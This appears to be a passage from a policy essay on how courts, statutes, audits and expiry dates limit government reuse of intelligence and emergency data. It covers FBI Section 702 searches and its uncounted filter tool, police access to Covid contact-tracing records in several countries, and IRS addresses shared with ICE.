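The argument is much weaker for *Hasbajrami*. A trial judge's opinion does not bind other judges, and DeArcy Hall wrote that hers applied "only to this case". She declined to say whether searches under the current rules are constitutional, because Congress had tightened the rules in 2018. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves the FBI's procedures, disagrees with her. According to Croner, it has repeatedly refused to treat a search of stored data as a separate constitutional event. In March 2026 the Congressional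 Research Service wrote that if the Second Circuit affirms her decision, the surveillance court could go on allowing searches without a warrant while trial judges in New York could throw out the results.

Rulings of this kind also take a long time to arrive.

| Case | What the authorities did | Ruling on the breach | Delay | The practice by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasbajrami | FBI searches, 2011 | 2024 | 13 years | Congress had changed the search rules |
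| Moalin | NSA tip from bulk records, 2007 | 2020 | 13 years | Congress had ended the bulk programme |
| Dreyer | Navy search, 2011 | 2015 | 4 years | The government was correcting its rules |
| Dwyer | Police request for records, 2013 | 2022, by the EU court | 9 years | Still lawful under Irish statute |
| Chatrie | Geofence warrant, 2019 | 2026 | 7 years | Google had moved the data onto users' phones |

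In most of these cases, someone other than the judges had changed the practice, or begun to, before the final ruling. That weakens the claim that rulings guide the police, though an earlier stage of the same litigation may have prompted the agency to act. Other apps still store their users' locations, so *Chatrie* is still widely relevant. But as NC Criminal Law points out, nobody yet knows whether a valid geofence warrant is possible, and until a court decides, officers who get an invalid one can keep relying on it in good faith.

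Judges can also avoid deciding whether there was a breach. The good-faith exception lets them assume that a search was unlawful and still admit the evidence, which leaves the police without a ruling on whether the search was lawful. The Fourth Circuit's one-sentence decision had much the same effect until the Supreme Court intervened.

Orin Kerr, the law professor who argued *Davis v. United States* in the Supreme Court in 2011, also pointed out that a defendant who cannot benefit from winning has little reason to bring the challenge, so courts may never make the rulings that are supposed to guide the police. Hasbajrami and Chatrie did keep going, Hasbajrami with support from advocacy groups, but such groups cannot take up every case. In *Davis* the Court hinted that it could solve this by giving the benefit of a new rule to the one defendant who persuades it to overturn an old one. Very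 few convictions would be lost as a result. Chatrie asked the Court to make an exception to the good-faith rule, but it declined to hear that part of his case.

Even if the man on the concourse persuaded a court that the drug squad had no right to search the station footage, he would probably still go to prison, as long as the officers had followed the procedures in force. The next dealer they caught that way would have a much better chance of avoiding prison, but only if someone told him that the police had used the cameras.

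## Do search rules and audits keep intelligence data from routine use?

A defendant may wait years for a judge to rule on a secret search, and Hasbajrami waited 13 years. Supporters of supervised sharing want to catch improper searches within weeks by requiring officers to justify each search beforehand and having others check it afterwards.

Section 702 is the best documented system of this kind. Because the FBI also does police work, an agent could search its intelligence data for evidence of tax fraud without any transfer between agencies. Search rules are the main safeguard against this.

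### From the yearly certification to the audit

Each year, the government submits a certification to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for each subject on which it wants intelligence. The four subjects are foreign governments, terrorism, weapons proliferation and, since 2025, international drug trafficking. The court, advised by outside lawyers, reviews the agencies' rules and how well the agencies have followed them.

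Analysts then choose the targets themselves. They must reasonably believe that the target is a foreigner abroad who is likely to have information on one of the four subjects. The *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog, puts the number of targets in 2025 at about 350,000. The FBI received raw messages from only about 3 per cent of them, or roughly 10,600, because it may see only those relevant to its own full national-security investigations.

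The minimisation rules usually require agencies to leave an American's name out of their reports unless the reader needs it to understand the intelligence. The FBI must normally delete unreviewed messages within five years after the certification expires.

An agent may search the stored messages only if the purpose is to find foreign intelligence, specific facts suggest that the search will find some, and the search is narrow enough to avoid pulling up much else. For example, an agent could search for an Ohio dentist's phone number because a suspected foreign spy had called it twice, but not merely out of curiosity about the dentist.

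The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024 requires a supervisor or an FBI lawyer to approve almost every search for a US person in advance. The FBI's deputy director must approve searches for politicians and journalists. A team of seven FBI auditors checks these searches every week, and the Justice Department must check each one within 180 days. Careless agents lose access until they retrain, and the FBI refers deliberate misuse for discipline.

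These searches can be valuable. PCLOB describes a 2023 case in which the FBI ran a search on an American who had been researching specific infrastructure sites. The FBI disrupted a possible attack less than a month after first identifying him.

### Searching only for evidence of a crime

Until 2024, FBI agents could also search the messages solely for evidence of crime. In 2018 Congress required them, in ordinary criminal investigations, to get a court order before reading the results of such a search about an American. By September 2023 the FBI had never applied for an order, although officials had reported several incidents in which it should have. The surveillance court's November 2020 opinion described 40 searches in investigations of health-care fraud, gangs, bribery and other matters.

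The 2024 law bans searches made solely to find evidence of crime, with two exceptions. One is for threats of death or serious injury. The other is for litigation and mainly covers searches for material that prosecutors must preserve or give to a defendant, so it can help the defence.

PCLOB counts 114 crime-only searches in 2024 and 1,081 in 2025. The FBI told PCLOB that it had more disclosure duties in 2025, which may explain some of the increase, and the 2025 figure may count some searches more than once. The 2024 figure seems inconsistent with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), which mentions 348 crime-only searches between September and November 2024 alone. The two counts may treat duplicates or searches about foreigners differently. Officials say none of the searches since the new law has been improper.

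The ban limits what agents may look for, but an agent who comes across a crime while reading messages for a proper reason can still report it. The agencies accepted a stricter rule for the new drug-trafficking collection. Before the NSA or CIA passes on evidence of an American's drug crime that is not itself foreign intelligence, a senior official must find in writing that the crime involves large quantities or makes drugs deadlier, and that sharing the evidence is necessary to protect against serious crime. The government told the court that this rule would help keep the programme from becoming "an instrument of ordinary crime control".

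The other three collections have no such threshold. The court accepted this because they are less likely to pick up ordinary crime.

### The FBI's record before the reform

In March 2017 the FBI, against its lawyers' advice, searched the data for more than 70,000 identifiers, such as email addresses, linked to people with access to its own buildings and systems. Agents ran other improper searches in 2017 and 2018, including some on people they were considering as informants. In October 2018 the surveillance court held that the FBI's procedures, as agents applied them, did not satisfy the statute or the Fourth Amendment.

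The problem then got worse, or at least more visible. A later court opinion, released in May 2023, reported about 278,000 improper searches in 2020 and early 2021. EFF (2023) criticized the court for giving the FBI "all-but-endless do-overs".

Some of the searches concerned politics. Agents ran searches on 133 people arrested during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd, and an analyst ran searches on 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst thought a foreign government was trying to influence the campaign, but the Justice Department found that only eight of the search terms had a strong enough link to foreign activity. Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing by a legal policy institute that wants a warrant requirement, also lists searches on journalists, political commentators and members of Congress.

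The software made such mistakes easy. Until the summer of 2021, an agent's search included Section 702 data unless the agent opted out. Agents could also run a "batch job", a long list of search terms with a single justification, so one misunderstanding could produce thousands of improper searches.

The FBI then made agents opt in to searching intelligence data and required a lawyer's approval for batch searches of 100 or more terms. Searches about Americans fell from 3.17 million in the first half of 2021 to 223,041 in the second. The new rules explain less of this drop than it seems, because one user had run nearly all of the 3.17 million searches while looking for possible victims of Russian hacking.

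### Fewer searches and a high compliance rate

The FBI's reporting year runs from December to November, so the "2024" figure includes more than four months before the reform law.

| Reporting year | Months covered | US-person search terms | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | December 2021–November 2022 | 119,383 | Annual training |
| 2023 | December 2022–November 2023 | 57,094 | Written reasons before each search, from September |
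| 2024 | December 2023–November 2024 | 5,518 | Reform law, from 20 April |
| 2025 | December 2024–November 2025 | 7,413 | First full year under the law |

The figures count unique search terms, so an agent who searches for one email address ten times adds only one to the total. A term can also belong to a company.

The number of search terms had already halved before Congress acted, and the law mostly made existing FBI policies permanent. Neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has properly studied why the number kept falling. Officials suggested to PCLOB that paperwork, constant audits and fear of discipline deterred agents from searching, including some who had good reason to. The Justice Department has also heard that some agents read through the messages instead of searching them, which takes longer but may leave no search for an auditor to check.

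The increase of about a third in 2025 is small compared with the earlier fall. Searches on politicians, journalists, religious figures and their organisations rose faster, from 227 to 839. The FBI had not surveyed the reasons, but thought operational need and greater familiarity with the rules were likely causes.

According to PCLOB, 98.5 per cent of the FBI's US-person searches from April to November 2024 followed the rules. The figure for the full year to April 2025 was 98.66 per cent. If that rate also applied to the 7,413 search terms in the 2025 reporting year, about 99 would have been used in breach of the rules.

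In the reviews that the surveillance court summarised in April 2023, only about 1.8 per cent of searches failed the three-part standard, compared with about 0.7 per cent under the new law. The samples differ too much for an exact comparison, but the fall in the number of searches has probably protected more people than the improvement in the error rate. Local results also varied a lot, and in one FBI division 46 of 396 searches failed the standard.

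The full audit covers only searches that agents label as being about Americans. In one quarter of 2024, reviewers found 56 mislabelled US-person searches, compared with 2,275 that the FBI had counted. That gap is modest, but the figures also had a larger omission.

### The filter that nobody counted

Since 2014 one of the FBI's main systems had included a "participants filter". After running a search, an analyst could open a list of people who had communicated with the targets, see how often each one appeared, and select a name to read that person's messages.

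The FBI did not treat using the filter as a new search, so an analyst who selected an American needed no approval and gave no written reason, and the system did not record each use. The issue came up in August 2024 during a Justice Department review of a field office. In February 2025, the department decided that using the filter was a search because the system used the selected person's account as a search term. The FBI switched the filter off, rebuilt it so that each use counts as a search, and later switched it back on.

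The filter was in use throughout the period covered by the 98.5 per cent figure. The Brennan Center argues that nobody can now know how many searches the FBI ran in 2024, or how many were abusive. A tamper-evident log would not have helped, because searches made with the filter were not logged.

Suppose agents ran 1,000 recorded searches, of which 985 followed the rules, and also used the filter 200 times to select Americans. None of those 200 uses would have had the required approval, so the true compliance rate would be 985 out of 1,200, or about 82 per cent. Most of the 200 might still have had a good reason.

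PCLOB's staff thought the risk to privacy had probably been minimal. Except in rare cases, the filter showed only messages that the analyst's first search had already found. The Justice Department also thought most uses would probably have met the three-part standard if the first search did. Its investigation found no sign of improper uses, but there were so few records that it was unlikely to find many.

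The staff are right that the filter gave analysts little they could not already see, but it also helped them single out Americans, which the approval rule is meant to control. Suppose a search on a foreign official returns 5,000 messages, 12 of them from the Ohio dentist. An agent reading about the official might never reach those 12, but could find them in a few seconds with the filter.

PCLOB's report also carries less authority than one approved by the full board. President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members in January 2025, leaving it without a quorum. The staff published the report in April 2026 without a vote, under the one remaining member, Beth Williams. In 2023 a majority of the full board had recommended requiring court approval for searches about Americans, and Williams had dissented. Still, the staff had access to classified material, and the Justice Department's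 inspector general had also concluded that the FBI's widespread improper searching appeared to have ended.

### An overdue court opinion

On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court renewed its approval of the programme for another year. Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) cites an anonymous source who said the judge had raised concerns about filtering tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies. According to the Brennan Center's summary of newspaper reports, the FBI had been using a second filter much like the first, and the NSA and CIA had similar tools.

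The judge ordered the agencies to "re-engineer the filter tools" to follow the rules on Americans, according to a New York Times report based on the administration's talking points and quoted in The American Prospect (2026). Wyden (2026) wrote in a letter to other senators that the opinion describes "serious abuses".

The opinion was still secret in late November. Federal law requires the government to review significant opinions and release them within 180 days, so this one was due by 13 September. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence published the previous year's opinion, with redactions, on 12 September 2025, two days before its deadline (ODNI, 2025).

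In *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, Laperruque (2026) accused the administration of breaking the law to conceal its own misconduct. EPIC, a privacy group, sued on 24 November to obtain the court's opinion.

Without the text, it is hard to tell how serious the new problem is. Wyden has seen classified material that the public has not, but he has campaigned against these searches for years. The PCLOB report does not settle the question, because its staff assessed the procedures the court had approved in 2025. If the newspaper accounts are right, the 2025 search counts are also incomplete, so both figures in the apparent rise from 5,518 to 7,413 omit an unknown number of searches.

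### Surveillance under a repealed law

The secrecy matters more because Congress has been debating whether to renew the law. In April 2026 Wyden agreed to support a 45-day extension after the Republican and Democratic leaders of the Senate intelligence committee promised to press for the opinion's release (Nextgov, *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal*, 2026). The administration did not release the opinion.

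Democratic support for renewal then collapsed. Sledge attributes this to Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, to temporarily lead the intelligence director's office. The law lapsed in June.

Transition rules that Congress wrote years earlier allow collection to continue until the current order expires on 17 March 2027. The programme now depends on that order, whose reasoning is not public.

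Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats seeking a renewal, want it before the new Congress sits. Their party won both houses in the midterm elections, and Baratta thought the new majority would probably insist on reforms (*Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, 2026).

Critics most want a warrant requirement, like the one the trial judge imposed in *Hasbajrami*. Someone outside the FBI would make the decision. But if agents needed a warrant only for what the FBI called a search, the requirement would not have covered the participants filter. The Brennan Center's proposal avoids part of this problem by requiring a warrant before agents access Americans' messages at all. Congress would then have to decide what happens when an agent reads a foreign spy's mail and finds an American's reply in it.

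### MI5's undeleted data

Britain gives judges a larger role in issuing warrants. For many intelligence powers, a minister signs the warrant and an independent judicial commissioner must approve it. The commissioners also inspect what the agencies do with the data afterwards.

In 2019 it emerged that MI5, the domestic intelligence service, had been storing intercepted material in systems without proper controls on copying, review and deletion. Adrian Fulford, then the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, called its handling of the data "undoubtedly unlawful". In January 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the agencies, found serious failings going back to late 2014. Ministers and judges had kept approving warrants partly because MI5 had assured them that it handled data properly.

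The tribunal did not cancel the warrants or order MI5 to destroy the data, because it thought doing so would harm national security too much. So a stronger approval process did not protect people when the judges were mistaken about what happened after approval, and MI5 faced limited consequences once the truth came out.

According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a coding error in a November 2020 software update stopped one FBI system from deleting certain emails and chats. The FBI wrongly kept about 72 million items, some of them collected under Section 702. Staff opened 130,514 items after the system should have deleted them, and the FBI sent out information from the overdue material 193 times. An audit that checked only whether each search had a good reason could have passed every search that returned this material.

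### When the software does the sorting

The agencies define a search as using one or more terms to retrieve stored messages. The stricter rules apply if a term is likely to identify a particular American. Both the definition and the stricter rules assume that an agent knows whom or what to look for, but newer software can itself supply the name.

A program could read the stored messages overnight and rank people by how likely they are to be helping a foreign spy. If it put the Ohio dentist at the top of the list, nobody would have asked a supervisor for approval, because the agent never entered her name or number. Lawyers could argue that the program searched for her when it gathered her messages, much as the Justice Department reasoned about the filter. But the department took ten years to notice the filter, and a ranking program may look even less like a search.

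The surveillance court's 2025 opinion describes automatic alerts that the FBI used to label items, for example by marking emails and chats as empty. The alerts may have run searches of their own. Their labels could also delay deletion, because other software might treat a labelled item as already reviewed. The court thought the "empty" label had probably done little harm, but the FBI could not tell which labels the alerts had added.

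A larger automated system at the NSA took identifiers from the agency's surveillance under Executive Order 12333 and used them to search Section 702 data without anyone confirming that each search met the standard. The government said turning the system off would "significantly degrade" the NSA's reports. It also argued that the searches were proper because NSA policy already limited whom the agency could target. The judge did not think the evidence fully supported that conclusion and demanded more information, but still approved the programme.

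One remedy would be to apply the approval rule to results, so that a supervisor would have to agree there was a good reason before an agent could see a result naming an American. This would cover the dentist, but it could create far more work. The FBI's seven auditors have to check 7,413 search terms a year, or about 20 each a week. If a program picked out 1,000 Americans a day, each auditor would have 1,000 to check a week.

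Supervisors could instead approve the program before it runs, by examining what it searches for and testing it on old data. This would work well for software with one narrow task, such as finding victims of a particular hacking group, but less well for a language model that summarises everything of interest, because nobody can list in advance what its summaries will include.

At the station, a search rule would stop the detective who uploads a photograph of the man on the concourse. But suppose the security service has a program that summarises each day's footage for the bombing inquiry, and one summary mentions a small drug sale at 18:10. Nobody has searched for the man, so there is no search to approve or audit. Whether the drug squad hears about him depends on what the law allows the service to do with evidence of a crime it was not looking for.

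## Do emergency promises hold when police want the data?

Governments often promise to use data gathered in an emergency only for that emergency. The Covid-19 pandemic tested such promises in several countries at about the same time. Health authorities collected records of who had met whom and who had visited which restaurant. Almost none of the people in these records were suspected of a crime, but detectives soon saw that the records could show who had been near a murder.

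The records were plain lists of contacts and visits, so these cases test limits on collected data and only indirectly limits on AI outputs.

### Singapore makes an exception for serious crime

Singapore's TraceTogether app used Bluetooth to record which other users had been nearby. It stored the encrypted records on the user's phone for 25 days and sent them to the health ministry only if the user tested positive and entered a PIN. People could carry a small token instead of using the app. In June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, said the government would use the data only for contact tracing.

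No statute backed Balakrishnan's promise to limit the use of TraceTogether data. Under section 20 of Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code (CPC), police could order anyone to produce data for a criminal investigation. Balakrishnan (2021), in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, told parliament that he "had not thought of the CPC". According to the news site Mothership (2021), a member of the public had asked him in late October 2020 whether police could use the data in murder cases. His staff checked and told him that police could, and that police had already asked for the data once. Most Singaporeans found out in January 2021, after an MP raised the matter.

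Tan (2021), speaking for the home affairs ministry in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, said the police request concerned a murder in May 2020. Police got nothing useful from it because the suspect's phone did not have the app.

The government could have exempted the app from section 20. Instead, it passed a law in February 2021 that let police use the data for serious offences. MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), a notice from the digital ministry, lists seven categories:

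- weapons and explosives
- terrorism
- killing and life-threatening injury
- drug offences punishable with death
- escape from custody by someone likely to harm others
- kidnapping
- rape and similar sexual assault

An official who used the data for anything else risked two years in prison. The list resembles Stuntz's serious-crime limit. It would protect the man on the concourse, because Singapore reserves the death penalty for larger quantities of drugs.

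Before the list of offences had passed, some members of parliament asked to add molestation and crimes against vulnerable people. Tan refused, though he called it a very tough balancing act. He also conceded that the limit might not always hold, because if one trial covered both a serious and a minor offence, it would not be feasible to separate the data used to investigate them.

The police hardly needed the new power. *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data* (Shanmugam, 2022) states that they had not used the data in any investigation since the first request. Shanmugam's supporters could call this restraint, but it also suggests that the government broke a promise to millions of people for very little benefit. Jonathan Kok, a local lawyer quoted in *Countries vowed to restrict use of COVID-19 data* (Tarabay, 2021), said that a record of whom someone had been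 near was circumstantial evidence at best.

It is hard to say how much trust the government lost. Balakrishnan reported that in the month after the disclosure, 350 people asked for their data to be deleted, while 390,000 joined. But the government had already announced that people would need the app or token to enter many public places, and some people told reporters they would switch it off when they were not going out.

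MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024) says that by 1 February 2024 the authorities had deleted all personal tracing data except that from the murder case. Police will keep that data indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction or sentence. This is a reasonable precaution even though the data was useless to the investigators, because a defence lawyer may want to know what they looked at.

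In 2026, an MP asked how many infections TraceTogether, which had cost about S$180 million, had found. The Ministry of Health answered in *Assessing TraceTogether's Contribution to COVID-19 Contact Tracing* (2026) that the detailed records no longer existed. The 2021 law had allowed the government to keep anonymous statistics, so it could have kept its promise and still been able to answer.

### Two apps in Australia

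Western Australia launched its SafeWA app in November 2020. Visitors to a venue scanned a code, and the app sent their name, phone number, location and time of arrival to a central database. The state premier, Mark McGowan, promised that only contact tracers would have access. But according to *When Trust Fails Purpose* (Morris and Bunn, 2023), the app's privacy policy allowed disclosure to anyone with a legal right to demand the data.

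From 5 December, people who refused to give their details at certain venues risked a year in prison or a fine of up to $50,000. Christopher Dawson, who was also the police commissioner, imposed that requirement as the state's emergency coordinator. Nine days later, his officers obtained an order for the data.

Western Australian police were investigating the murder of Nick Martin, a former motorcycle gang leader shot at a Perth speedway. They mainly wanted to find witnesses, and the health department gave them 1,639 check-ins. By late May 2021 the police had sought SafeWA data seven times, including for a stabbing, a possible quarantine breach and an assault that cut someone's lip. ZDNet's *Auditor finds WA Police accessed SafeWA data 3 times* reports that the department supplied data for three of the requests but not the other four. The department's director general had warned the police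 in March that their requests could damage public trust.

In all, police received the details of more than 2,400 people. McGuirk's *Police in Australia co-opted COVID-19 apps to fight crime* gives a figure of 2,439 for the speedway alone, but that does not match the 1,639 check-ins and is probably the total for all three requests.

McGuirk also found no sign in court that the data had helped police catch the killer, who had crawled in through a hole in the fence and presumably never checked in. Phone records, camera footage and a gunsmith's entry in a firearms database pointed to him. The check-ins could still have led police to useful witnesses. The killer pleaded guilty, so the evidence was never tested at trial.

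Western Australia's emergency law already had a kind of exclusionary rule for this data. Information that a person gave in obeying a direction was inadmissible against that person in almost any criminal case. The rule did not stop the police from looking for witnesses, because they wanted leads rather than evidence.

McGowan's government tried to reach an agreement with the police and failed. The Batemans Bay Post's *Top WA cop defends accessing tracing data* reported that Dawson made no apologies for lawfully obtaining the data. In June 2021 parliament took three days to pass Western Australia's *Protection of Information* Act (2021), which forbids almost every use of the data except contact tracing, overrides other state laws, makes the data inadmissible and requires its destruction, normally after 28 days. Anyone who misuses the data can go to prison for three years. But police could keep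 using what they had already obtained by court order, for the original or a related purpose. Morris and Bunn argue, fairly, that a law so short and so quick to pass could have been in place from the start.

The Act covers venue check-ins but doesn't seem to cover the border passes people needed to enter the state. The police ran the border pass system themselves and used its data in more than a dozen investigations, including drug cases and a breach of a restraining order. The data will go to the state archive after 25 years, according to InnovationAus' *WA Police to retain COVID border entry data for 25 years*.

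Australia's federal government had taken more care with its app, COVIDSafe, in April 2020. A ministerial order limited the data to contact tracing from the day before the launch, and parliament replaced the order with a statute within three weeks. The *Privacy Amendment (Public Health Contact Information) Act 2020* made it a crime, with up to five years in prison, to collect, use or disclose the data for anything but a few listed purposes. Police could use it only to investigate breaches of the privacy rules. The Act also made it an offence to decrypt data on someone's phone, and it overrode any other Australian law that conflicted with these bans. Singapore had no such clause, so section 20 still applied to its app's data, contrary to what its minister had said.

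The ban seems to have held. The OAIC's *Report under Part VIIIA of the Privacy Act 1988* (2022), from the national privacy regulator, records no complaints in its last six months. The inspector who oversees the intelligence agencies found no evidence that any of them had deliberately used the data.

But COVIDSafe held very little data that police could have wanted. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Fourth and final report on the operation and effectiveness of COVIDSafe* (2023) counts 7.9 million registrations and only 792 uploads of contact data, or about one for every 10,000 people registered. SafeWA recorded more than 217 million check-ins in six months, each with a place and a time. Although the two apps ran in the same country during the same pandemic, the federal statute cannot explain all of the difference between them, because some of it must be due to SafeWA's data being far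 more useful to a detective.

### Mainz and the invented infection

German restaurants had to record their guests' names in 2020, and many told guests that the lists served only to trace infections. Police asked for some of the lists anyway. Niedernhuber (2020), in *Die Verwendung von Corona-Gästelisten zur Strafverfolgung*, describes how the federal parliament rushed a new section into the Infection Protection Act. The section took effect on 19 November 2020, and its fourth paragraph barred using the data for anything other than tracing infections.

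About a year later, a man fell as he left a restaurant in Mainz and died of his injuries, and police wanted to find witnesses. The restaurant used Luca, a private check-in app that encrypted each visit so that the health office could read it only with the venue's help. Murphy (2022), in *Germany’s Covid tracing app data used illegally by police*, cites reports that the health office simulated an infection at the restaurant at the request of police. The office then gave police the details of 21 guests, and officers questioned them.

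Dieter Kugelmann, the state's data protection commissioner, opened proceedings against the authorities. In his office's statement, *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der Luca-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft*, he said he worried that prosecutors and health officials had either not known the law or ignored it. They admitted acting unlawfully.

Luca's design failed because two parties could decrypt the data by cooperating, which they did, and the encryption could not check whether anyone was ill. The statute did better in one respect, since nobody could argue afterwards that the transfer had been proper. In Western Australia, the police commissioner could defend his officers by correctly saying that they had obeyed the law.

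The scandal led politicians to ask about other cases. A report to the Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz, the state parliament, describes several earlier uses of contact data by investigators. The state's senior prosecutors thought most of these were acceptable because the crimes were serious. The exception was a case about a sexual insult to a member of the restaurant staff. The report also describes a case in which investigators accessed contact data after the ban. In Bavaria, the government knew of no Luca cases. Its reply to the Bayerischer Landtag describes a bar owner who, without being asked, gave police a page of his guest list after an attempted killing, but the officers did not use it.

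### Israel turns a counter-terrorism tool on the sick

In Israel the data moved in the opposite direction, from counterterrorism to public health. The Shin Bet, the domestic security service, already collected phone data in bulk to prevent terrorism. In March 2020 the government issued emergency regulations that let the agency trace infected people's recent movements and warn anyone who had been near them. Other regulations let police use phone locations to check that people were staying in quarantine.

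The police power lasted about a month. A parliamentary committee refused to extend it in April 2020, after members objected that it harmed privacy more than it helped. Days later, Israel's Supreme Court held that the Shin Bet could not go on tracing patients under emergency regulations alone. The court left parliament free to authorise the tracing, and parliament did so in July 2020, though Tarabay describes the ruling as a ban.

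In March 2021 the court restricted the Shin Bet further. Human contact tracers could handle most cases by then, so the court let the agency track only patients who would not cooperate with them. When the Omicron variant appeared that November, the government revived the wider tracking by emergency regulation, then dropped it within a week.

These rulings constrained the government, and they came much faster than the ones in *Hasbajrami* or *Moalin*. But they dealt only with the use of the database against the virus. The Shin Bet had the database before the pandemic and kept it afterwards, which is why the government could restart the tracing almost immediately.

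### France after the state of emergency

Contact tracing ended because the authorities lost interest in it. Terrorism has no such natural stopping point, and the French parliament extended the state of emergency declared in November 2015 six times.

In the first three months of France's state of emergency, police carried out more than 3,000 searches on the orders of prefects. These led to hundreds of criminal cases, many of them about drugs or weapons, and only a handful of terrorism investigations. The emergency law required officers to record any offence they came across and inform the prosecutor. Prefects also put about two dozen environmental activists under house arrest before the Paris climate summit, arguing that the police were too busy with terrorism to handle disorder as well.

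In February 2016 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, struck down the power to copy everything on a phone or computer during a search, because no judge had to approve the copying and police could do it even if they had found no offence. Parliament restored the power in July, after the attack in Nice, but required a judge to approve any use of the copied data.

The emergency ended on 1 November 2017, two days after a counter-terrorism law took its place. The law let the authorities close places of worship, set up security zones, restrict where suspects could travel and search homes. It was milder than the emergency powers because a judge had to authorise a home search beforehand and the grounds had to concern terrorism. These four powers were due to expire at the end of 2020, but Parliament extended them to July 2021 and then made them permanent.

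Activists were much safer from searches under the 2017 law than under the emergency powers. This supports the law's defenders, who say it freed France from an open-ended emergency by replacing crude powers with supervised ones. But ordinary French law now allows house searches based on a person's suspected dangerousness, which it did not in October 2015.

### The Olympic cameras

The trial of algorithmic video surveillance at the Paris Olympics was due to end on 31 March 2025. The law let the software look for eight kinds of event, such as an abandoned bag, a fire or a dangerously dense crowd, and banned face recognition.

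An independent committee under Christian Vigouroux, a senior administrative judge, reported in early 2025 that the results depended heavily on the task and the place. The software was fairly good at detecting people who entered a closed area or moved against the flow. It was poor at detecting abandoned objects, and most of the national railway's alerts about them were false. The Sénat later took these mixed results as a reason to continue.

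The government first tried to extend the trial through a clause in a transport security bill. The Constitutional Council removed the clause in April 2025 because it had too little to do with the rest of the bill, leaving the trial without authorisation. The bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps then provided for a trial until the end of 2027. This is the renewal that Molac and Huwart failed to delete. On that timetable, the software is still experimental in December 2026, more than two years after the 2024 Games that were used to justify it.

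The trial has produced no scandal about drug dealers or pickpockets. The worry is that supporters can use either good or bad results to argue for the next extension, by saying that the software needs more time if it works badly and that it has proved itself if it works well.

### Do expiry dates work?

Expiry dates are meant to ensure that a power lapses unless someone makes the case for keeping it, but they have a mixed record.

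France gave another algorithm, which scans communications data for signs of terrorism, an end date of 2018. Parliament extended it twice and made it permanent in 2021. In the United States, 16 provisions of the Patriot Act were due to expire in 2005, and Congress made 14 of them permanent the following March. Congress repeatedly renewed one of the other two, which the government had once used to justify bulk collection of phone records, until it lapsed in 2020. Section 702 lapsed this June after 18 years.

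The pandemic laws worked better. Singapore's minister declared the tracing systems unnecessary after 5 January 2024, and the law then required their deletion. Australia's health minister ended COVIDSafe in August 2022, and the department deleted the data within seven weeks.

These few laws are not a representative sample, but the pattern makes sense. Health officials had no use for contact lists once they stopped tracing contacts, and the systems were expensive to run. Police forces and security services always have new suspects to investigate, which gives them a reason to keep the data. An expiry date therefore seems to work best where the agency holding the data no longer wants it, which is unlikely to be true of the security service at the station.

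Legal protections also need to last until the data is deleted. The COVIDSafe statute and its penalties expired on 16 November 2022, five weeks after the department reported that the data had been deleted. If the law had lapsed first, police could have used their ordinary powers to ask for any remaining data.

### Tax returns and immigration enforcement

One American case tests a statutory limit on a much larger scale, though the data had nothing to do with an emergency. Millions of immigrants without legal status file tax returns, as the law requires, and give the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) their addresses. Congress made tax returns confidential in 1976, with exceptions. One exception lets the IRS give certain information to an agency investigating a non-tax crime if the request includes the taxpayer's name and address.

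In April 2025 the Treasury agreed to use this exception to help Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) find people it suspected of immigration crimes. ICE asked about roughly 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS supplied about 47,000 addresses.

Judges have disagreed about the agreement. One in Washington refused to block it in May 2025. A federal appeals court upheld that refusal on 24 February 2026 because it read the exception as covering addresses. Another Washington judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, had halted the transfers in November 2025, and a judge in Massachusetts then barred ICE from using the data it had received. On 26 February 2026, Kollar-Kotelly found that the IRS had broken the law nearly 43,000 times because ICE had not supplied proper addresses for the people it asked about.

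The two Washington outcomes are compatible because the appeals court considered what the agreement allowed on paper, while Kollar-Kotelly considered what the IRS had actually sent. She could find a breach because Congress had written a specific condition. If the statute had only told the agencies to share data responsibly, a breach would have been much harder to establish. However, the condition did not stop the transfer, and agents will still know any addresses they visited before the ruling.

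### Which limits held

| Case | Limit at the start | What the authorities obtained | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceTogether | A minister's statement | Nothing useful, from one request | A law allowing use for serious crimes |
| SafeWA | A premier's promise and a partial ban on evidence | Details of more than 2,400 people | A near-total ban |
| COVIDSafe | A criminal offence that overrode other laws | No known police use | Deletion, then repeal |
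| Luca in Mainz | A statutory ban | Details of 21 people | An admission and an inquiry by the regulator |
| Israeli phone tracking | Emergency regulations | Location checks on people in quarantine | Parliament ended the checks |
| American tax data | A statute with exceptions | About 47,000 addresses | Conflicting lawsuits |

The two promises not backed by law failed the first time police wanted the data. This did not require bad faith from anyone, because existing law did not let McGowan and Balakrishnan keep their promises, and police investigating a murder have no duty to follow a politician's public assurance.

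Statutes did better, but Mainz and the tax data show that officials will sometimes break them or fail to read them. The COVIDSafe law had the most useful combination of a flat ban, a prison sentence for breaking it, and a clause that overrode every other law police might cite. Singapore's list of crimes for which police can use the data is a serious alternative for anyone who thinks solving a murder matters more than keeping a promise. The list would have been much easier to defend if the government had announced it before people installed the app.

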